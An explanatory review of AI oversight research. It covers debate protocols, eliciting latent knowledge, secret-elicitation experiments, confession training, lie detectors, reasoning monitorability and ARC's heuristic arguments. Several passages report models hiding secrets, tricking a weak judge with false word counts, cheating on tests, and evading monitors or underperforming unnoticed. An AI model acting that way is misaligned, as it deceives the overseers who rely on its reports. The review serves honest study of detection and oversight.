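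Questioning saved copies of a debater, much as the rewinding protocol does, can stop Alice from changing her story. It doesn't help when she doesn't know where the flaw in her argument is, because she can then answer every question consistently. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

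### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by removing the tree. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob checks them. To defend her claim about RSA-2048 this way, she would have to write out a division for every possible factor, and she would never finish.

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is how much the first AI has to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that has changed a large program. In an ordinary debate, a second AI might say that one function gives the wrong result. The first traces through the function, the second challenges a single call to a library, the first cites the library's manual, and the second replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can check the version without reading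 the program. In a doubly-efficient debate, the first AI would have to begin by documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Saying how likely each step is

Prover-estimator debate, which the same paper introduces, keeps the tree but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. The first version appeared in June 2025 with an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are among the authors of the corrected version of July 2026. The protocol works roughly like this:

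1. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob says how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. At the bottom of the tree, a person gives the answer.

Alice earns points when Bob's probability estimates are wrong in the direction she predicted, and more points the further off they are. Suppose she defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she is probably right, but he was only 10 percentage points off. If she hides the error in the same way one level down, he will be only about 1 percentage point off, so an obfuscated argument earns her very little.

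But a dishonest Bob can use the same answer against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs all of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it could equally well be any of the ten. He has now declared the main claim certainly false, while being only 10 points off about each part, so an honest Alice earns little too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a win only if her argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

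chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means a robust argument. In the example with ten subclaims, a 0.1 probability of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion certain to change, so ρ is 10. If a majority of studies decides the question and two thirds of the studies are in favour, ρ is about 4 however many studies there are.

Under this protocol, Alice loses with any argument in which a flaw could hide so easily, even if she is arguing honestly. The protocol doesn't help anyone find a hidden flaw. Rejecting an honest argument is a safer mistake than accepting a flawed one, and Alice needs only one stable argument to win, but some true claims may not have one.

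The guarantee against lies is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't cover each one. Bob's work grows very fast with the number of subclaims, q. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct one, because each step requires knowing the right answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

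### Rejecting an argument that is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a simpler job. If he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims at random and the debate continues from there. He doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, or even estimate how likely they are to be true.

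In one example, an AI has written a social science paper that relies on a modelling assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do both, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance of catching a lie, or just over 1/4.

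Now suppose she says that 50 of the 99 qualify. A single error brings the number down to 49 and reverses the conclusion. If Bob checks one of the 50 papers at random, he may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error. He would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

To measure this for any argument, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative. Every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that makes this possible:

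ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

He then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. Since any set of errors that matters has a total weight of at least 1, he picks one of the errors with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 papers he gives each a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If the rules limit ρ to 4, the 66-paper argument can proceed, but Alice loses if she makes the 50-paper one. The robust computations that a single AI can prove are a special case of arguments with a small ρ.

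#### Three levels down

Whether a published paper is correct is a large question in itself, so Alice has to break that down as well. Suppose the tree has three levels, with 99 subclaims at each split and a limit of 4. Li and colleagues prove that a single run then catches a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64, whatever Alice does. They give a general formula for how many runs are enough, without exact constants, and a figure for this tree follows from the same bound. The chance that n runs all miss the lie is at most

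(63/64)ⁿ

which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 191. A person answers one question at the end of each run, so 191 answers give at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom.

An honest Alice wins every run if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and the person never makes a mistake. But if the person wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true answers, a true claim has only about a 15 per cent chance of surviving all 191 runs. The conference organiser had the same problem with her 66 checks. The rules could allow a few failures, but catching a lie would then take more runs.

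This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. It works for every question instead of only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. That should make training easier, though the paper reports no experiments.

#### When one error is enough

Li and his co-authors also prove that no method can do much better as long as it treats human judgement as an oracle. If every split in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, then being right with probability 1 − δ takes at least

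(1 − 2δ) × ρ^d

answers from the oracle. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. The total includes Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, as well as the answers she actually gives. The table applies both bounds to three levels with 99 subclaims at each split, taking δ as 5 per cent.

| How the subclaims decide the conclusion | ρ | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a lie | Fewest answers any method needs |
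|---|---|---|---|
| By majority, and Alice says two thirds are true | 4 | 191 | 58 |
| By majority, and Alice says 50 are true | 50 | about 374,000 | 112,500 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | about 2.9 million | about 873,000 |

In the last row, random runs would take about three times as many answers as going through the whole tree. Bob might as well go through the tree himself and name the error he finds. This is doubly-efficient debate, in which the person answers just one question. The tree has only 970,299 questions at the bottom, so an AI could probably check them all, and doubly-efficient debate would then be the better choice for the first row too. The new protocol makes more sense for deeper trees. At ten levels, the full tree would have about 9 × 10¹⁹ questions at the bottom, far too many for Bob, while a limit of 4 would mean about 3 million runs, which is still a lot of human answers.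 For ordinary debates, Irving and his co-authors suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions, so that people need to judge only some of the debates.

The bound is a problem for safety claims of the form "no step in this plan is dangerous", because one dangerous step makes the claim false. If the plan is short, Bob can check every step. If it is too long for that, random checks aren't enough, and he needs a different argument that the plan is safe. For example, a plan might have three safeguards, any one of which would be enough to make it safe. If Alice says that all three work and the plan is unsafe anyway, she has lied about all three, so Bob can catch her by checking any one of them. For mathematical steps, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest requiring proofs in Lean.

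Li and colleagues argue that people should in any case be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That seems fair for a survey of published papers, but some plans can fail at a single step, and a true claim that such a plan is safe may have no robust argument behind it. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could do better by exploiting the limits of what Alice can compute, or by knowing more about how people judge than an oracle's answers reveal.

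### True statements that serve another aim

A debate can lead the judge to the right verdict but also leave them with other beliefs that nobody has checked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not what the debate is about. Since there may be many true arguments against the bridge, she can talk about rusted bolts and missed inspections and leave out a flaw in the design. She wins the debate, and the judge also comes to believe that poor maintenance was to blame.

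To study this mathematically, Holland and his co-authors use a version of doubly-efficient debate for people who don't always give the same answer. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob challenges her figure, the judge tests it by collecting many answers to the same question. The judge has to let small errors pass, because no reasonable number of answers would reveal them. Alice can therefore shift every figure slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact she wants to convey. If each shift, Δ, is small enough, it hardly affects who wins, but over T steps the amount she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling.

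The leak would be very slow under the rules they analyse. Δ has to be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until after more than five million steps. Under the same rules, the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one challenge, so the number of questions can stay constant and still be enormous. Both figures come from the constants in a proof, and a practical version might look quite different.

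Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge Alice when her figures drift in one direction over many steps. Averaging over 100 steps makes it possible to detect a shift about a tenth as large as before, but gives the judge more work. This helps against a steady bias in numbers that have a correct value, but it is much less clear that it would help with the bridge, where Alice only chose which true statements to make. Bob could tell the judge about the design flaw, but he is arguing that the bridge is safe.

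## Can an AI be trained to report what it knows?

The SmartVault's predictor must have information about tampering, in some form, to predict what a camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting an AI to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The knowledge is latent because the AI uses it without stating it.

### Two ways to answer a question

The predictor first infers what is happening and then turns the result into a video. The plan is to add a reporter, a part of the model that shares the first stage but answers questions instead of producing video. People train the reporter on cases they understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope its answers will stay truthful when a stronger AI does things that nobody can follow.

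To show how this could fail, Christiano and his co-authors imagine that the AI and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The person's network might have variables for where the diamond is, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and what the video shows. The AI's network might have a variable for what is at each point in the room, but none for "diamond".

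One possible reporter is a direct translator, which uses the predictor's inferences about each point in the room to determine whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and answers accordingly. Another is a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would believe after seeing them.

Suppose the person thinks beforehand that the diamond has a 90 per cent chance of staying safe. She gives 9.9 per cent to a theft in plain view and 0.1 per cent to a theft that leaves a perfect fake. If the video shows a diamond, she can rule out the theft in plain view, so

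P(safe | video) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9%

The human simulator therefore outputs that the diamond is there. If the predictor has inferred that this plan involves a fake, the direct translator outputs that the diamond is not there.

| What happens | Person's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
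| A robber carries it off in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photo over the lens, but crookedly | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get them right, so training on them doesn't favour the direct translator. If the fourth case gets into the training data with the person's label, training penalises the translator for answering correctly. With 100 such mistakes among 100,000 labels, the simulator gets a perfect score, while the translator has 100 correct answers marked wrong. Removing every mistake would only make their scores equal.

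Real models don't reason with tidy Bayes nets, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that a method meant to work in the worst case should still work on a predictor that does. It adds that a messier predictor would probably make honesty harder to train.

### Better training data

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ideas in a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which it could produce a dishonest reporter. One plausible counterexample defeats the method.

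The builder might start by collecting correctly labeled cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person could run the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose and label the result. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, he might exploit one that an observer who checks only a few would miss. A reporter that imitates the observer would give the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would answer all these cases correctly. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

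AI assistants might teach people that physics, perhaps with the help of debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest and capable, but object that the teaching may take too much compute. Developers train the predictor by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. This may need much less compute than any method that also produces explanations people can follow. For example, training a model to predict how a protein folds may take far less than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. If so, people using a similar amount of compute would never catch up with the predictor.

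The builder could also search for the change to the human network that gives the best predictions, and have people adopt it. But the best network may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the video and still not know whether the diamond was there. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls matching the AI's concepts to people's "ontology identification". Its authors expect the worst mismatches to have no correspondence as clean as the one between atoms and solid objects.

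### Penalties

If the data can't separate the two reporters, developers could choose between them by something other than their answers. Training would then minimise

errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since the reporters make equally few errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

A penalty on complexity may favour the translator only while the predictor is small. The translator needs a kind of dictionary, which may get longer as the predictor grows. The simulator needs a model of how a person reasons about everything relevant, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. If describing the person takes a million numbers, and the dictionary takes ten for each of the predictor's variables, the translator is simpler only if the predictor has fewer than 100,000 variables.

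A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the person's whole network to answer one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But translation also gets slower as the predictor grows, and the simulator may not need to reason very well to get through training. Adding very hard questions might not help, because both reporters may fail a question that depends on breaking a code. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't rule out that some set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

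Another version rewards the reporter for relying on early parts of the predictor's computation. The translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has worked it out, while the simulator usually has to wait for the video. A competent robber can reverse this advantage. He first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and he plans to steal the real one only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, so the simulator can report that it is safe before the translator can tell whether it will be stolen.

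People could also compare answers across many situations. Suppose two plans are almost identical, except that in one a torn screen makes the tampering visible. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that plan looks like a simulator. The breaker can respond with a reporter whose answers are chosen to look consistent as well as convincing. Christiano and his co-authors suspect that there is always some way to do this, but admit that their argument is far from conclusive. A dishonest reporter might need more computation than an honest one if it can't predict which answers people will compare.

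In December 2021 Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors had different views. By the end of 2022 he had turned to a related plan, which is to check whether the diamond looks safe "for the normal reason". This plan needs a formal account of explanations called heuristic arguments. The original problem still has no agreed solution.

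### Does an honest translation have to be the right one?

Even a reporter that translates from the predictor's variables may attach people's words to the wrong variables. Any consistent set of statements can be made true by choosing freely what its words refer to. Training leaves almost that much freedom, because the only evidence of what "diamond" should refer to inside the predictor is a list of people's answers.

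Suppose the predictor has 1,000 variables, each on or off, and people have labelled 20 cases. A reporter could pick some of the variables and output "yes" whenever an odd number of them are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules. If no case's pattern of variables can be built by combining the others, exactly 2⁹⁸⁰ of the rules match all 20 labels, even if the labels are nonsense. On the next case, half of those rules will typically output "yes" and half "no".

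A preference for simple rules would remove nearly all of these, and each new label would remove about half of the rest. But both remedies still judge rules by people's answers, so they may favour a rule that tracks what people believe. Asking which variables the predictor uses helps more. Christiano and colleagues suggest one sign that an AI knows something: a feature of its computation tracks the fact, and this improves its predictions. A variable for the diamond's position would pass because the predictor needs it to forecast the video, but one that records whether an odd number of 500 unrelated variables are on would fail because it wouldn't improve the forecast.

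This is a way of judging examples, not a method for training a reporter. Researchers who study the insides of models could label what particular parts of the predictor do, and developers could reward the reporter for matching those labels. The reporter would then have to use information about how the predictor works, but it would also learn the researchers' mistakes.

### Would success prove too much?

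Another objection is that a guaranteed method would be implausibly powerful. Suppose a method always produces a reporter that never gives a false "yes" and gives a correct "yes" in at least one case beyond its training data. Developers could add that case to the data and train again. If they could keep doing this, the reporter would eventually cover every case, however strange.

In some strange cases, the right answer depends on what people care about. If a machine turned the diamond into its mirror image, the owner wouldn't mind. If it did the same to her dog, the dog would look healthy and then starve, because a mirror-image body can't digest ordinary food. A reporter that never wrongly reported "the dog is fine" would have to treat the two cases differently. But its training data contained only plain facts, so it is hard to see how it could have learned what matters about a dog.

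One reply is that training on the reporter's own answers adds no information. If the last reporter answers correctly about mirror-image dogs, the original data and the method's assumptions must already have been enough to work out those answers. Small risks would also add up in practice. If each round independently has a 99 per cent chance of adding no mistakes, the chance that 100 rounds add none is only about 37 per cent.

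The reporter also doesn't have to settle every case. It can answer "unclear", and the owner can reject the plan. Christiano and his co-authors ask only for true answers to narrow questions, such as "will the dog be able to eat?" This seems to answer most of the objection, but the reporter still has to recognise which cases are unclear, and the owner has to think of asking about food.

### Models with something to hide

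No SmartVault exists to experiment on, so researchers use language models that hide something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while refusing to reveal it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word. The second follows an instruction written in a simple code without revealing what it says. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, but claims not to know the user's gender. A smaller AI then tried to guess the secret with the help of various techniques.

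When the smaller AI questioned the models directly about their secrets, it did best by starting their answer with words such as "My secret is" and letting them continue. This and a similar trick succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, although a guess at the gender would have been right half the time. Almost nothing worked for the secret word.

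Techniques that read the models' internal computations helped less. A model may not need to represent the secret internally when it refuses to answer, which would leave these techniques nothing to read. They had appeared much more effective for the secret word in an earlier draft, but the researchers had trained that model on little except its secret, which left unusually strong traces. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training removed this advantage. The researchers knew all the secrets in these experiments because they had planted them.

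*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines concealment that the researchers did not create. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the information. The researchers asked 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts.

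The censored models told the truth more often when they continued an ordinary document instead of replying as an assistant. Showing them 16 truthful answers to other questions first also helped, as did training them to be honest about unrelated subjects. No technique removed all the false statements. The models were good at judging whether their own answers were false, and did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

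The researchers again knew the answers, because they had taken the facts from a model without this censorship and checked them with another model. The document that worked so well also attributes the model's words to an "unbiased AI", so a model can complete it by writing what an unbiased source would say. Many such sources exist for Tiananmen Square, but if nobody has ever understood the vault's plan, the model has no informed writer to imitate.

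### Models that read other models

The closest thing to ARC's reporter is probably an activation oracle, a language model that takes in another model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training such models on about a million examples. Training the smallest took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles sometimes make things up or give vague answers, and that nobody can verify that an answer reflects the activations. An oracle may also reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and answer from that. On any question the text answers, it would then score as well as an oracle that reads the activations. Like the human simulator, which it closely resembles, it would fail when the other model has worked out something that isn't in the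 text.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that some oracles developed blind spots for particular concepts after training on the activations of models that conceal a particular word. The experimenters could look for these blind spots because they had chosen the words, but someone relying on an oracle to find out what a model is hiding would not know where to look.

### Confessions

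OpenAI has tried rewarding models for admitting what they did wrong. As Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, the model first answers a request and then writes a separate report on whether it did what the user wanted. Developers reward the report only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even if it admits to cheating.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests. Cheating is then more likely to earn the reward for the answer. Lying about it in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, an honest confession is more likely to be rewarded than a lie.

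In one experiment, the model had to answer requests while following rules about the number of words in each sentence, such as writing a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge, a weaker model, was bad at counting. During training, the model learned tricks such as putting "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge got worse at noticing failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions. Although it couldn't count reliably, it could check a single sentence that the model pointed out, and the confessions became more accurate during training, until they were right nearly every time an answer broke the rules.

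The researchers knew the truth here because they could count the words. For later tests, they defined in advance what would count as bad behaviour. Training generally made the model more likely to admit to it, except in a test of deliberate underperformance, where full admissions became rarer. Barak and colleagues attributed most of this decline to borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason. Models also confess less reliably when they are confused than when they break a rule on purpose. A model may also answer honestly about everything on the list but leave out something nobody thought to include.

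Confession training doesn't require the judge to know the truth beforehand, so it would be useful to the vault's owner. But it favors honesty only if the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false denial. If the tampering relies on unknown physics, the judge might reject a true confession that the video is fake and believe a false claim that the diamond is safe, because the video supports it.

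### Lie detectors

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests four ways to tell whether a model is lying, which it defines as making a false statement while believing it to be false. One detector is an AI judge that reads the reasoning the model writes while working towards an answer. Two others are probes, small classifiers that look for signs of lying in the model's activations. The fourth asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspicious answer and looks for a pattern in the replies.

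They first told 31 models to lie about facts the models knew, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide a belief. One of these believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates her words into French, but says that it has no information about her gender. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is

(share of lies caught + share of honest answers cleared) / 2

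so a coin toss would score 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to hide a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

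They needed such a check because a model trained to say something false may not be lying. It may have come to believe the statement, or it may repeat it by rote. They examined seven families of models from earlier work and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model that was meant to think its user was female assumed the user was male 23 per cent of the time.

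Cooney and colleagues point out that checking what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore include a lie in a test only if they already have some way to detect it. Tests of models that have been told to lie also require someone to know the right answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a rule from the Liars' Bench collection that counts a reply as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

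A probe may also learn to recognise something that often accompanies lies rather than the lies themselves. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and reports failures. Small errors in a test can also greatly change a probe's measured performance. The creators of one of the probes had reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a mistake in how the published code set the alarm threshold, the figure fell to 73.2 per cent.

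They still think lie detectors could be useful alongside other tools, but that current methods are far from able to support a claim such as "there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this model does not believe it has this goal". On GLM 5.1, a large open model, their best detector that didn't use written reasoning reached 0.91. Suppose it is right 91 per cent of the time about both lies and honest answers. If a model is as likely to be lying as not, and the detector classifies its answer as honest, the chance that it is honest rises to only 91 per cent. Running the same detector again adds little if whatever caused an error the first time is still there.

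### Less revealing reasoning

The detector that did best on trained models depends on models continuing to write down what they are thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. It could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing.

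These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. Even so, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading what a model writes. OpenAI knew there was something to find because it had told the model to evade. An auditor who doesn't know that, and who reads reasoning that shows nothing suspicious, can't tell whether the model had nothing to hide or left something out.

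## Can an explanation that nobody reads certify a property?

A model can leave things out of its written reasoning, but its behaviour still depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the SmartVault example comes from, wants to work out from the weights how a model will behave, without expecting people to follow the working. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation in a formal language that may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would use the explanation to calculate a number, such as the chance that the model does something catastrophic. People would need to understand only that number and have a reason to trust it.

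### Independent until shown otherwise

ARC's explanations are heuristic arguments. A proof settles a question for good, while a heuristic argument gives a best estimate that later arguments can change. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a simple rule. If nobody has pointed out a connection between two events, multiply their probabilities:

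P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so x and x + 2 should both be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². This suggests infinitely many such pairs exist, though nobody has proved it. The same reasoning suggests that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, which is wrong because one of them is always even. Once someone points this out, the estimate falls to zero for every pair after 2 and 3.

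The circuit below behaves like one of the paper's examples. Its inputs x, y and z are coin tosses, each 0 or 1. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

m = x XOR z

A = (x OR y) AND m

B = (y OR z) AND m

output = A XOR B

To estimate how often the output is 1, a program can go through the gates one at a time and treat the inputs to each as independent. Each OR gate gives 1 with probability 3/4, and m is 1 with probability 1/2, so A and B are each 1 with probability 3/8. The output is 1 when exactly one of A and B is, which gives a first estimate of

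2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64 ≈ 47%

The table shows how the estimate changes as someone points out connections.

| Connection pointed out | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 | 46.9% |
| A and B both need m to be 1 | 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) | 18.8% |
| Both OR gates give 1 whenever y is 1, so the output needs y to be 0 and x and z to differ | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 12.5% |
| "x and z differ" is the same condition as "m is 1" | 1/2 × 1/2 | 25% |

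The last figure is exact, since the output is 1 for two of the eight possible inputs. But the third estimate is further from the truth than the second, even though the connection it adds is real. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any estimator to avoid this, and they warn that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. A dishonest prover who wanted the output to look rare could point out the first two connections and leave out the last.

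They also list properties that a sensible estimator should have. For example, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and the estimates for an event and its opposite should add up to 1. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all the listed properties, and one of their own attempts sometimes produced probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some kind of circuit were too high, it should already have lowered them.

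### Why not a proof?

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to find the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove how accurate it was. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, describes what it learned in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0 per cent. Other proofs fall between these in length and use some understanding of how the network works. Better understanding gives a shorter proof of the same bound.

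Shorter proofs are necessary because the number of inputs grows so fast. A model that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million, and each extra number multiplies this by 64. But as the proofs got shorter, even the best bounds got looser. A proof has to allow for the worst way the parts of a network could interact, including parts that have little to do with the task.

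Suppose 100 irrelevant parts each add something between −1 and 1 to the score of a wrong answer, and the right answer is ahead by 50. A proof based only on these limits has to allow for a total of 100, so it can't rule out a mistake. If the 100 effects are independent and average zero, the chance that they add up to 50 or more is less than one in 100,000. Someone making a heuristic argument can use this probability, because they can assume the effects are independent until someone finds a connection.

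ARC concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long term. Its heuristic explanation of the small transformer gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike the bounds, these estimates can be too high.

A program also needs some way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. Something with a 1 in 2 chance of happening by luck costs one bit, and something with a 1 in 4 chance costs two. The total is

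surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once you have it

In ARC's example, a circuit with eight inputs gives TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time. This explanation takes 1 bit and leaves about 106 bits of surprise. A full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, and "P or not P" is always true. Matching up all the gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. ARC hopes to use gradient descent to find explanations for which the bits they take and the surprise they leave add up to a low total, so nobody would have to write or read them.

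### Uses for the vault's owner

An explanation could help the SmartVault's owner notice tampering. Suppose that in the training data, the camera and the pressure plate under the diamond both give normal readings on the same 90 per cent of days. If the readings were independent, both would be normal on only 81 per cent of days, so something must connect them. The explanation is that the predictor computes some quantity that determines both readings. Nobody has to know that this quantity tracks the diamond. When the AI proposes a new plan, a program checks whether the same quantity still accounts for the normal readings, and flags the plan if it doesn't.

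This is how Christiano's plan for mechanistic anomaly detection would work. In a 2023 interview with Xu on his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan introduced heuristic arguments as essentially a way of formalising what a mechanism is. The method doesn't need a reporter to answer questions, so it avoids the risk of training a human simulator. But there has been little progress on it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Most of ARC's effort now goes into explaining why models do well in training at all.

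Estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic is a more definite problem. Developers could build a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not, then estimate how often it would flag an output as catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs works badly if catastrophes are rare, because 10,000 runs will probably miss one that happens once in a million runs.

Suppose an explanation shows that the detector goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one in a million chance. The Alignment Research Center points out that the chance of a catastrophe is then

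10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe by sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸, or over 30 years at a billion samples a second. The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If one unusual request can trigger all three, the chance of a catastrophe could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The detector also has to be right about what is catastrophic. A model more capable than the detector might fool it, and even a perfect estimate of how often the detector goes off would not reveal this.

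### Beating random samples

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. ARC conjectures that every network has a fairly short explanation that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can in the same computing time. To rule out explanations that just contain the answer, ARC requires the explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

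The program also can't extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones unless the explanation supports it. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, and the explanation gives an estimated average output of 0. The program tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would estimate an average close to 1. Without support from the explanation, ARC's program would raise its estimate only to 100 in a million, or 0.0001. This restriction matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could also pass 100 tests in a row.

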